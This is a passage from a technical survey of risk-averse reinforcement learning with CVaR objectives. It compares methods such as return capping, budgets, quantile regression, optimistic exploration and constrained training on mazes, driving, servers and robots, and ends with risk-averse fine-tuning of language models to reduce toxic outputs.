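
Kim and Min used a table and equal step sizes in one of their two experiments, a grid world, so the split can't explain an advantage there. In the other, a small decision tree, they made the step size for g a hundredth of the step size for f, so the split may have helped. The split could also help with neural networks, which can learn g with a loss designed for probabilities, but Kim and Min leave deep learning to future work.

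#### Random starting budgets

In the second change, the agent draws its starting budget from a normal distribution around the current best estimate η. The standard deviation falls to zero in stages during training. In the grid world, it was 45 for the first 2,000 episodes, then 30, then 15, and 0 from episode 6,000.

The budget determines how boldly the agent behaves. If it is above every possible return, every extra point reduces the shortfall, so the agent is risk-neutral. If it is below every possible return, there is never a shortfall and all actions look equally good. In the Guarded Maze, an agent with a budget of −32 has no reason to stop wandering, because a return of −32 meets the budget. With a budget of 5, wandering leaves a shortfall of 37, but reaching the target with a return of 2 leaves only 3. The agent learns how to succeed from episodes with high budgets, and it can use that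 knowledge when it later acts more cautiously.

#### Results

In the decision tree, the agent receives a random initial reward, then chooses up to twice between a guaranteed reward that ends the episode and a riskier option with a higher mean. At α = 0.1, the best policy takes the guaranteed reward at the first choice if the initial reward is −0.2 or less, and at the second if the total so far is 1.1 or less. In the grid world, the agent moves in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. It loses 1 point per step, gains about 50 at the goal and loses about 50 if it hits an obstacle.

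| CVaR at α = 0.1 | Risk-neutral policy | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid world | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about 90 percent of the gap to the best policy in the tree and half the gap in the grid world. Learning was also steadier than with the original budget method, which settled on a suboptimal policy in the tree. The grid-world gain is modest in practice. The penalty for a collision alone is about 50, so even the best policy's worst tenth of episodes probably consists mostly of collisions.

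Another grid-world test separated the effects of random budgets and pretraining, in which the agent first fits f and g to episodes from a risk-neutral policy. The agent failed to find a good path without pretraining, even when it used random budgets. After pretraining, it found a safe path with or without random budgets, but did so faster and more consistently with them. Kim and Min describe pretraining as optional, but it mattered more than random budgets in this test.

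### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning takes another route to the tail. Instead of a single expected return for each action, the agent learns the whole distribution of returns, Z(s, a). This distribution satisfies

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}r+\gamma Z(s',a')$$

where the D means that the two sides have the same distribution. A common version represents each distribution by a list of quantiles, for example 100 of them. After every transition, the agent multiplies the quantiles for the next state and action by γ and adds r, which gives a set of targets. It then nudges each of its estimates. The estimate of the β-quantile moves up in proportion to β for a target above it, and down in proportion to 1 − β for a target below it. The movements balance when a fraction β of the targets lie below the estimate. This procedure is called quantile regression,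 and it learns from every transition, good or bad.

An agent that knows the whole distribution of future return can compute any risk measure from it, so several researchers had the agent choose the action with the best CVaR in each state. Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this rule does not, in general, optimise either static or nested CVaR.

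#### Two counterexamples

The examples work for a range of probabilities. Suppose an attempt at a task fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives a reward of 1, and α = 0.2.

In one example the agent makes an attempt. If it fails, the agent chooses between a second attempt with the same odds and a sure payment of 0.01. At that point the second attempt has a CVaR of 0, because it fails in more than 20 percent of cases. The rule therefore picks the sure payment. The return is then 0.01 in 30 percent of episodes, so the static CVaR is 0.01. If the agent had always tried again, both attempts would have failed in only 9 percent of episodes, and the static CVaR would have been

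$$\frac{0.09\times 0+0.11\times 1}{0.2}=0.55$$

In the other example, the agent chooses at the start between a sure reward of 0.01 and an attempt that repeats automatically once if it fails. The learned distribution for the attempts has a CVaR of 0.55, so the rule chooses them. Under nested CVaR, the sure reward is better, because the state after a failure has a value of 0 and is reached with probability 0.3, which makes the value of attempting 0 at the start as well.

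The rule fails to find the best static policy in one case and the best nested policy in the other. The inconsistency arises because the agent learns distributions for whole sequences of steps but, when choosing an action, ignores earlier rewards and the rest of the distribution at the start.

#### Tracking a threshold

Lim and Malik's remedy is to add a budget to the choice of action. At the start, the agent takes the action with the best CVaR and sets the budget b to the VaR of that action's return. After each reward, it updates b to (b − r)/γ and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall, which it computes from the learned distribution:

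$$\mathbb E\big[(b-Z(s,a))_+\big]$$

If the agent has learned the distribution for the policy that always tries again, the VaR at α = 0.2 is 1. After a failed attempt the budget is still 1. A second attempt has an expected shortfall of 0.3, and the sure payment has a shortfall of 0.99, so the agent correctly tries again.

The agent keeps only one distribution for each state and action, whatever the budget. Lim and Malik therefore assume that the optimal policy is unique and depends only on the state. They show that under somewhat stronger conditions the correct distributions are a fixed point, meaning that further updates don't change them. They leave open whether the agent converges to this fixed point.

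The agent may settle on the wrong policy. Suppose it has learned the distribution for taking the sure payment after a failure. The VaR at the start is then 0.01. With that budget, the sure payment leaves no shortfall and a second attempt has an expected shortfall of 0.003, so the agent keeps taking the sure payment. The wrong policy is therefore also a fixed point. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects to taking the threshold from a distribution the agent is still learning, and proposes Trajectory Q-Learning, which has a convergence guarantee and covers other risk measures. Searching over all starting budgets, as Muni and colleagues do, also avoids this problem.

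#### Mixed results

Lim and Malik compared the two rules on a task with three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Always making the safer choice is best only when α is below roughly 0.6, but the per-state rule makes it in the last state whenever α is below roughly 0.8, because it ignores how the random rewards average out over the three steps. Their method had a better CVaR at every level they tested. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options when trained on prices from 2005 to 2015 and tested on prices from 2016 to 2019. In the video game Asterix at α = 0.25, the per-state rule had a worse CVaR than ordinary risk-neutral training, while their method did better overall across three training runs.

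Luo and colleagues got much weaker results when they adapted both rules to their own tests. Neither rule produced a reasonable policy for landing the spacecraft at α = 0.1, and both generally did badly on the simulated robots.

### Adding a quantile term to the gradient

CVaR is the average of the VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Luo and Delage use this identity to combine the CVaR policy gradient with quantile learning. Their objective is

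$$\omega\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big]$$

where β is a level drawn evenly between 0 and α, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Both terms equal the CVaR, so the goal stays the same for any ω. The difference lies in how the agent estimates the gradient. For the CVaR term it uses the worst episodes, as usual. For the other term it uses all of them, because planning step by step works for VaR.

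The agent learns v(s, β), the β-quantile of the return from state s, by quantile regression. For each episode it draws a starting level and updates the level after every reward, by finding which quantile of the next state's return matches what remains of the target. It then scores each action. In the simplest form, the score is

$$\beta-P\big(r+\gamma v(s',u)<v(s,\beta)\big)$$

with u drawn at random between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, an action that falls short of the current quantile 5 percent of the time scores 0.05, and one that falls short 30 percent of the time scores −0.2. The policy gradient makes actions with positive scores more likely, so the agent learns from good outcomes as well as bad ones.

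The policy depends only on the state, which makes it simpler to train, but it can't be optimal when the best policy has to remember past rewards. Luo and Delage haven't proved that the quantile updates converge to the best state-only policy from an arbitrary starting point.

They compared the method with several others on the maze, landing and pendulum tasks from the previous section. The predictive policy gradient, an earlier method by Kim and Min, weights each reward by the predicted probability that the episode's return will fall in the tail.

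| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Landing a spacecraft, α = 0.2 | Balancing a pendulum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | failed | slow | cautious but slow |
| Mixture policy | not tested | slightly better than the CVaR policy gradient | faster than the CVaR policy gradient |
| Return capping | high returns, but not always the safe path | high returns, with more risky landings | high returns, but didn't reliably avoid the risky area |
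| Predictive policy gradient | improved, then failed | failed | high returns, but didn't reliably avoid the risky area |
| Quantile term | safe path, learned quickly | nearly always landed on the safe side | high returns and cautious |

In the landing task, touching down on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the return. If nothing else varied, this would lower the CVaR at α = 0.2 by about 140, more than the 100 points awarded for a successful landing. Only the agent with the quantile term had learned to land on the left almost every time by the end of training.

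The results favour the quantile term, but its inventors ran the experiments and left out a technique for reusing older episodes that Mead and colleagues had used with return capping. The maze comparison was more favourable to return capping because the researchers gave it the correct cap. The predictive policy gradient may have done worse because it relies on a neural network to predict tail probabilities from the total reward so far, which Luo and Delage consider hard to learn. Predictive CVaR Q-learning depends on similar predictions, so its success with tables may not carry over to larger problems.

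### Optimistic exploration

An agent can learn from every transition and still fail if it never tries the right actions. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, address this with optimism about rarely tried actions, an approach that Wang and colleagues later used to limit regret. If F is the learned probability that the return is at most x, and the agent has tried the action n times, it uses

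$$\tilde F(x)=\Big(F(x)-\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\Big)_+$$

for every x below the highest possible return, where c sets the degree of optimism. The change takes probability from the worst outcomes and moves it to the best possible one. With c = 1 and n = 100, it moves the worst 10 percent. The CVaR at α = 0.25 then averages the returns between the 10th and 35th percentiles instead of the lowest quarter. After 10,000 tries it moves only 1 percent. The size of the shift comes from a statistical bound on how far a distribution estimated from n samples can lie from the true one.

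They tested the method at α = 0.25 on three tasks: deciding when to replace a machine, treating simulated HIV patients and treating simulated type 1 diabetes patients. In all three, it learned good policies faster than agents that explored by taking random actions. For the diabetes task, they tuned the settings on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. The table shows how often patients had dangerously high or low blood sugar during training.

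| Virtual patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The method doesn't avoid danger while it explores, so the reduction was a side effect of learning a good policy sooner. Keramati and colleagues say the method suits tasks where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

Keramati and colleagues' agent chooses the action with the best CVaR in each state, a rule that Lim and Malik later showed to be wrong in general. The rule did no harm in the machine-replacement task, where nearly all the randomness comes from the last decision. Keramati and colleagues proved that their estimates are optimistic for a fixed policy, but they have no such guarantee for an agent that is still changing its policy. Optimism doesn't depend on this rule. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, which has regret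 guarantees, combines optimism with budgets instead.

### What each method needs

| Method | Main requirement | Help with noisy evaluation | Help with poor exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy (Luo and colleagues) | tasks that need caution in few states | little | strong, if the risk-neutral part succeeds |
| Return capping (Mead and colleagues) | a good estimate of the best policy's VaR | yes | some, because successes count up to the cap |
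| Reward redistribution (Muni and colleagues) | a budget in the state, and so far a table of values | yes, mainly by reusing transitions | some, through random starting budgets |
| Predictive CVaR Q-learning (Kim and Min) | a budget, episodes of fixed length and, in the grid world, pretraining | yes, though the split itself may add little | some, through random starting budgets |
| Tracked threshold (Lim and Malik) | a best policy that depends only on the state | yes | none |
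| Quantile term (Luo and Delage) | learned quantiles and a policy that depends only on the state | yes | some, because successes count |
| Optimism (Keramati and colleagues) | visit counts and a limit on the return | none | strong |

The best method depends on why training fails. If failures have varied returns, as in the pendulum task, reducing noise in evaluation matters most. If many failures have the same return, the agent first has to find and repeat a success, so a risk-neutral component, pretraining or deliberate exploration matters more. Some of these remedies could work together, such as learning from redistributed rewards and exploring optimistically.

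None of these methods removes the need for many samples to estimate a tail. Reusing a transition for 5,000 budgets lets the agent learn more from a crash it has seen, but gives it no more information about how often crashes happen.

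## What risk-averse training changes in a policy's behaviour

When risk-averse training succeeds, the agent usually gives up some average return to do better in its worst episodes. For example, a driving agent leaves a larger gap to the car ahead, and a walking robot takes shorter steps on a ramp. Such behaviour is sometimes safer, but better returns in the worst episodes do not necessarily mean a lower chance of harm.

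### Driving behind an erratic leader

Greenberg and colleagues trained agents to follow another car for 30 seconds, as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car picks a random manoeuvre, and it brakes hard with probability 0.002. The agent acts twice a second on information that is 0.7 seconds old, which imitates a driver's reaction time. The risk level was α = 0.01.

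The agent trained with CeSoR, which makes dangerous conditions more common in training, had a CVaR cost 28 percent below the baselines. It kept a larger gap to the car ahead than the risk-neutral agent did, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the risk-neutral agent's rare collisions. The plain CVaR policy gradient had the same objective but ended with a worse CVaR than risk-neutral training, because its agent stayed so far behind the car ahead that the distance reduced its reward. A risk-averse objective therefore does not guarantee a risk-averse result, and the designer has to measure the tail of the trained policy's returns.

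Hard braking is also less rare in this game than its 0.2 percent chance per manoeuvre suggests. A drive contains 20 manoeuvres, so 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 3.9 percent, of drives include at least one hard brake. Even without the sampler, the agent would have met thousands of hard brakes over its 200,000 training episodes, so the experiment shows how it handles a danger it has practised often.

### Spare servers

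In another of their tasks, the agent manages web servers for an hour. About three requests arrive per second, and each occupies a server for one second on average. Once every three days on average, an unpredictable event doubles the arrival rate, which then falls back over several minutes. The agent can add or remove one server per minute, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The cost is the total time that requests spend waiting, plus 2 per server per second.

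A peak occurs in one hour out of 72, or 1.4 percent of episodes, so the worst 1 percent consists mostly of hours with a peak. The three agents prepared for peaks differently. The last column of the table shows the estimated queue length two minutes after a peak begins, which is the earliest a new server can help. The estimate ignores random fluctuations in arrivals.

| Agent | Servers in normal times | Cost of these servers per hour | Requests waiting after two minutes |
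|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4, more at peaks | 28,800 | 177 |
| CeSoR | 5, more at peaks | 36,000 | 57 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 8 at all times | 57,600 | 0 |

CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44 percent below the risk-neutral agent's and 17 percent below that of the agent with eight servers. A fifth server adds 25 percent to the server bill, but CeSoR's average cost was only 7 percent above the risk-neutral agent's because the extra server also shortens everyday queues. The agent with eight servers had almost no queues and would have seemed the safest of the three judged by queues alone, but its average cost was about 50 percent higher than CeSoR's.

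### Tetris

Tamar and colleagues changed the scoring of Tetris so that clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. Clearing four lines together therefore earned four times as much as clearing them one at a time. To clear four together, a player has to leave a deep, narrow gap in the stack and wait for a long piece while the stack grows towards the top.

Researchers trained two controllers from the same starting policy, one for the average score and the other for CVaR at α = 0.05. Over 10,000 games, the CVaR controller had fewer very low scores but a lower average. The controllers differed most in the weight they gave to deep gaps, which the CVaR controller avoided. The researchers could therefore trace the reduction in very low scores to a recognisable strategy, which is harder to do with a large neural network.

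### Robots outside the simulator

There is less evidence from physical robots. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained walking policies on flat ground in simulation and ran them on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Their method maximises the mean return subject to a lower limit on the return's CVaR. They compared two risk levels with ordinary PPO, running 15 trials per policy on each surface. One surface, called "grass", was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

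| Surface | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% success | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Grass | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Both risk-averse policies beat PPO on the two difficult surfaces, but the more cautious one was best only on the grass. On the ramp it took short steps and failed to climb in 30 percent of trials. The samples are so small that two equally reliable policies would still show a gap as large as the one between 85 and 55 percent on the grass about one time in ten.

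The simulated tests were larger, with ten training runs per risk level and eight kinds of disturbance. With drifting velocity readings or delayed joint commands, the policy for α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR. PPO was best on a slope and when joint stiffness varied, and the policy for α = 0.25 was best with changed friction.

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a single policy with an adjustable risk setting for the four-legged robot ANYmal. On a simulated obstacle course, the robot descended steep stairs safely on every attempt with the risk-averse setting, but fell on most attempts with the risk-seeking one. However, the risk-averse robot did not try to climb a 55-centimetre barrier that the risk-seeking robot usually managed. It also did not step into an 85-centimetre-deep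 pit, where the risk-seeking robot often crashed.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to the total cost. Some training methods limited the mean of this total and others limited its CVaR.

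| Method | Limit on | Collisions in simulation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 15.0% | not reported |
| TD7 | nothing | 12.0% | not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | mean cost | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | mean cost | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR of cost | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR of cost | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA (their method) | CVaR of cost | 1.7% | 1.52 |

VIA had the fewest collisions, but the other two methods that limited CVaR did no better than TD7, which had no limit. RCPO, which limited only the mean, came second, within the spread between training runs. How well a method optimised its objective evidently mattered at least as much as which objective it had. Making VIA's risk level stricter reduced collisions from 12 percent at α = 0.9 to 1.7 percent at α = 0.1. The robot also reached its goal more often, since a collision ends the trip.

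On a physical robot in a matching laboratory, VIA collided in 8 percent of 500 trials, nearly five times the simulated rate. He and colleagues point to sensor noise and motor delays. They also checked the trained network by computing every action it could take if each sensor reading were slightly wrong, then testing a sample of those actions for collisions over one control step. About 99 percent of states passed in both simulation and the laboratory, so the check did not detect the increase in collisions.

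### Hazards that never occur in training

Suppose that a hazard occurs with probability 1 in 10,000 per episode. The chance that it is absent from 1,000 training episodes is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.905$$

If a rare hazard never occurs during training, the data look exactly like data from an environment without it. An algorithm that learns only from sampled returns then produces the same policy for both environments, whatever the risk level. It can't learn to avoid the hazard, because nothing in the data distinguishes the actions that lead to it. If the hazard occurs in about one of every 10,000 episodes, a company that runs the policy for a million episodes should expect about 100 encounters.

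Testing has the same limit. A policy that fails in 0.3 percent of episodes has a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a failure. Passing all 1,000 therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 0.3 percent, which is 30 times the rate of the hazard.

More training helps slowly, because the 200,000 episodes of the driving game would contain about 20 instances of such a hazard, and nearly all of the updates would contain none. CeSoR's sampler helps only with hazards that the designer has built into the simulator. In the driving game, the designers' list of manoeuvres included hard braking by the leading car but not a child running into the road.

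Risk-averse training may also help with disturbances that were absent from training. Zeng and Dixit's policies were trained without sensor drift or delayed commands, and the risk-averse ones handled both better. This fits only loosely with the theory that CVaR protects against changes in the probabilities of conditions seen in training, because delayed commands were a new condition. A stable gait is useful against many disturbances. But PPO did best on the slope, which was also new, so a designer can't count on such transfer.

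### Harm that the reward leaves out

A risk measure depends only on the distribution of returns. If the reward doesn't record injuries, a policy that injures bystanders gets the same score as a harmless policy with the same distribution. Lowering α can't correct this, and it can lead to more injuries if the agent learns to avoid its longest delays by cutting through a crowd.

The driving game nearly had this problem. Greenberg and colleagues took its reward function from earlier work. It rewarded staying behind the leader, matching its speed and keeping to the lane, but had no explicit penalty for a collision. They added a penalty of 5 points for every time step in which the cars overlap. The agent avoids crashes partly because of this penalty, which no risk measure could have supplied.

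For example, Zeng and Dixit wrote a selection rule for their robot that tries each of the three trained policies and increasingly uses the one with the highest reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the best-rewarded policy within about two minutes. On the grass, it ruled out the policy for α = 0.05, which had the highest success rate of the three, because that policy earned less reward per second. They acknowledge that the rule doesn't account for the risk of failure and so doesn't favour safer policies with low rewards.

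### What a CVaR value says about failures

Policies with the same CVaR can have very different failure rates. Suppose one policy fails in 4 percent of episodes at a cost of 250, another fails in 0.1 percent at a cost of 10,000, and neither has any other costs. At α = 0.05, both have a CVaR of 200, although the first fails 40 times as often.

Some information about the failure rate does follow from CVaR. As Zeng and Dixit note, if the CVaR of the return at level α is at least some threshold, the return falls below that threshold in at most a fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.05 this allows one episode in twenty. A tighter bound requires knowing how much a failure costs. If costs are never negative, every failure costs at least F, and the CVaR cost C is below F, then the probability p of failure satisfies

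$$p\le\frac{\alpha\,C}{F}$$

If a policy's average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes is at most C, and each failure costs at least F, then its failure rate p is at most αC/F, because failures alone contribute at least pF/α to that average. With α = 0.05, C = 20 and F = 1,000, the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

The bound no longer holds when a failure can have a low cost. In He and colleagues' task, the cost counted steps near an obstacle, a collision ended the episode, and the limit on the CVaR was 10. A robot that crashed after three steps near an obstacle would have a cost of about 3, so the limit alone would have allowed a collision in every episode. It worked as a training signal that kept the robot away from obstacles, but it did not bound the crash rate. Any such bound also applies to the true CVaR in the training environment, not an estimate from sampled episodes.

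### When caution is costly or dangerous

Risk-averse training is expected to lower average performance while improving the worst outcomes. On flat ground, where no policy fell, Zeng and Dixit's most cautious robot took 18 seconds for a task that PPO completed in 12. A robot that spends most of its time on easy ground will therefore be slower most of the time and rarely benefit from its caution.

Caution does more harm where standing still is dangerous. At full speed, the same robot stopped advancing on the ramp, and also when a hidden cone trapped one of its feet. Stopping is an inconvenience in a laboratory, but it is dangerous for a robot that has to leave a burning building or a car on a railway crossing. The agent learned to be cautious in a simulator with flat ground, where a slow robot was in no danger.

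A risk-averse agent may not minimise average harm, even when its reward is accurate. Suppose a car faces an obstacle. Stopping causes a rear-end collision in 3 percent of cases, with a harm of 100. Swerving causes a worse accident in 0.5 percent of cases, with a harm of 400. The average harm is 3 for stopping and 2 for swerving, but a risk-averse agent may still stop to avoid the worse accident.

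| Risk level α | CVaR harm, stopping | CVaR harm, swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 3 | 2 | swerve |
| 0.05 | 60 | 40 | swerve |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | stop |

At α = 0.01 the agent stops, which causes six times as many accidents and 50 percent more total harm. At α = 0.05 both kinds of accident have a probability below α, so CVaR equals the mean divided by α and ranks the options in the same order as the mean. A designer who lowers α to prevent rare disasters may therefore get smaller but more frequent accidents. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the larger harm is irreversible.

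### Constraints and aversion to ignorance

Two other approaches address some of these gaps. Constrained training maximises the ordinary return while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. Aversion to epistemic uncertainty makes the agent cautious where it has little data.

| Gap | Tail objective | Limit on a separate cost | Aversion to epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes are rare but present in the data | closes it, if training succeeds | closes it, if the limit concerns the tail or the failure rate | only while data are scarce |
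| A possible hazard hasn't yet occurred | no | no | partly, if the model includes the outcome |
| The reward omits a harm | no | only if the designer defines a cost for it | no |
| The failure rate has no explicit limit | no | yes, if the limit is on the failure rate | no |
| The agent is too cautious | no | partly, since it is risk-neutral within the limit | partly, since the caution fades with data |

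#### Limits on cost and on the failure rate

A limit on a separate cost prevents the agent from offsetting harm with reward. High earlier rewards therefore no longer make it careless, as they can under static CVaR of the return. The limit can apply to the CVaR of the cost, as in He and colleagues' method and in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Zeng and Dixit's version is weaker because it has no separate cost and its threshold moves during training, following the policy's own VaR. Since the VaR is never below the CVaR, this keeps pushing the tail upward but doesn't guarantee any particular level.

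For a limit on the failure rate itself, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require

$$P(\text{the state stays in the safe set throughout the episode})\ge 1-\delta$$

where δ is the permitted failure rate. This differs from a limit on the average cost. If every unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is unsafe for ten steps in 0.5 percent of episodes has an average cost of 0.05, the same as a policy that is unsafe for one step in 5 percent of episodes. A limit on the average cost treats the two alike, but with δ = 0.01 only the first is acceptable.

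Their algorithm estimates the failure rate after each batch. Among the updates that should keep that rate within the limit, it picks the one closest to the update that would most improve the return. They prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay below a small margin. The margin depends on the error in the estimates, and their formula requires more than 8 million episodes per update to estimate the failure rate to within 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. A formula that took the rarity of failures into account would require about a hundredth as many episodes for failure rates around 1 percent.

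Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone this way and ran them on the physical machines without further training. They state that the practical version doesn't meet all the assumptions of the theory. The guarantee also concerns only the training environment, so the estimated failure rate leaves out any hazard that the simulator doesn't include.

A designer can also add a filter that corrects unsafe actions while the robot is running. According to *DiffCVaR* (2026), filters based on CVaR can give strong guarantees but tend to become too conservative in dense, fast-moving surroundings when their risk level is fixed. Learned methods that adapt the risk level usually offer only empirical evidence of safety.

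#### Caution that fades with data

Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, apply the risk measure to the agent's ignorance instead of to the environment's randomness. For each state and action, the agent keeps a probability distribution φ over the possible transition probabilities p. It starts by treating every next state as if it had occurred once, and adds one for each observed transition. The value of an action is then

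$$Q(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,p\sim\varphi}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big]\Big)$$

The inner expectation is risk-neutral, since the agent averages over what may happen next under each candidate p. The CVaR then averages over the worst fraction α of the candidates, which are the most pessimistic descriptions of the environment still plausible given the data.

The Bayesian method and optimising the CVaR of sampled returns treat an unseen hazard differently. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, and the agent has observed 1,000 steps, all safe. An agent that optimises the CVaR of sampled returns estimates the chance of a crash as 0. An agent using the Bayesian method at α = 0.05 plans as if the chance were about 40 in 10,000, which is 40 times the true value. After 100,000 steps with ten crashes, it plans as if the chance were about 1.9 in 10,000.

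This protection covers only outcomes that the model lists as possible next states, though these can include a crash the agent has never seen. Giving every state the same starting count also makes the estimates less responsive to experience when there are many states. With 1,000 possible next states, a starting count of one for each, and 1,000 observations, half of the estimated probability comes from the starting counts.

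As data accumulate, the agent's policy approaches the risk-neutral one. Wang and Zhou bound the remaining difference in value by a quantity that shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the smallest number of observations for any action. The bound is loose, since with ten states and α = 0.05 it holds with 95 percent probability only after about 23 million observations of each action. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a faster rate of n^(−1/2) for the error of a single step when n is large.

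In a coin-guessing game and an inventory problem, a risk-averse agent had a lower average value and less variation than a risk-neutral agent that used the same Bayesian estimates. But when the agents had only a fixed set of old data and demand was lower than expected, the risk-averse agent had a higher value. Agents that planned for the worst case within a fixed range of models did even better under low demand, but worse in other conditions.

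The method doesn't replace a tail objective, because its caution fades as the agent gathers data. In the maze with the guard, an agent with plenty of data takes the short route, which has the better average return, despite the occasional huge penalty. A designer who cares about both kinds of risk has to apply a risk measure to each.

Large neural networks can't keep a separate count for every state and action. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses an ensemble to predict failures of a simulated Go2 robot a short time ahead, and a filter to correct its actions. The ensemble's uncertainty rose when conditions differed from those in training. This can warn of an unfamiliar situation before the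 robot fails, but networks trained on the same data may also agree on a wrong prediction.

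## Risk aversion in language models

In research on language models, "risk-averse" can describe a training objective that gives extra weight to a model's worst outputs, such as abusive replies. It can also describe a model that prefers safe options to gambles, for instance when choosing between sums of money. Neither implies the other, so a model trained to avoid abusive replies may still advise a user to bet their savings.

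### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

Developers commonly adapt a language model to people's wishes with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response, and reinforcement learning then raises the average score. A penalty for moving too far from the original model π_ref helps to keep the text fluent. For a prompt x and a response y, the regularised reward is

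$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score and β the strength of the penalty.

Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, and the next state is simply the text so far plus that token. Once the prompt is fixed, the environment contributes no randomness. The return varies only because the model samples its response. A CVaR objective can therefore average the worst fraction α of the responses to each prompt:

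$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. Its algorithm generates responses to a batch of different prompts and trains on the lowest-scoring fraction α of the whole batch. Suppose half of the prompts are hostile and every response to them scores below −2, while 5 percent of the responses to ordinary prompts score −1. At α = 0.05, the algorithm trains only on responses to hostile prompts, so the failures on ordinary prompts have no effect on training, whereas the per-prompt objective would count them.

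They started from a model already fine-tuned on positive examples to avoid blindness to success. They used the whole batch for the first updates, then gradually reduced the fraction used to α, as in the schedule that Greenberg and colleagues designed for CeSoR. The tasks were to continue film reviews with positive sentiment and two kinds of online text without toxicity. The table shows the average scores of GPT-2's continuations for the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

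| Task | Original GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on film reviews is the largest but also the least certain, because those scores varied most across the three training runs. With GPT-J, which is about 50 times as large as GPT-2, the review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. Fluency declined slightly, with GPT-2's perplexity rising from 44.3 to 47.4. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed set of good texts.

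The tail in these results is the set of hardest prompts, and the scores are averages over continuations of those prompts. They are evidence that the model handles hostile text better, but they don't measure how often it fails on an ordinary prompt.

### One model for every risk level

A company may want more caution in medical advice than in fiction. With a fixed α, it would have to train a separate model for each use. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model that takes α as an input. A small network turns α into weights for five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which control how tokens influence one another. The method adds about 1 percent to the parameter count and 8 percent to the training time.

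The method finds the tail with a second network rather than by sorting responses. This network learns a threshold η(x, α) for each prompt x and risk level α, using the formula that expresses CVaR as a maximum over η, so the threshold moves towards the VaR.

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and further ones on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three benchmarks were film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and Safe-RLHF, which measures harmful responses in 19 categories. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of Pythia-70M's scores at two of these levels, and higher is again better.

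| Model | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 / 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 / 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 | −0.460 / −0.400 |
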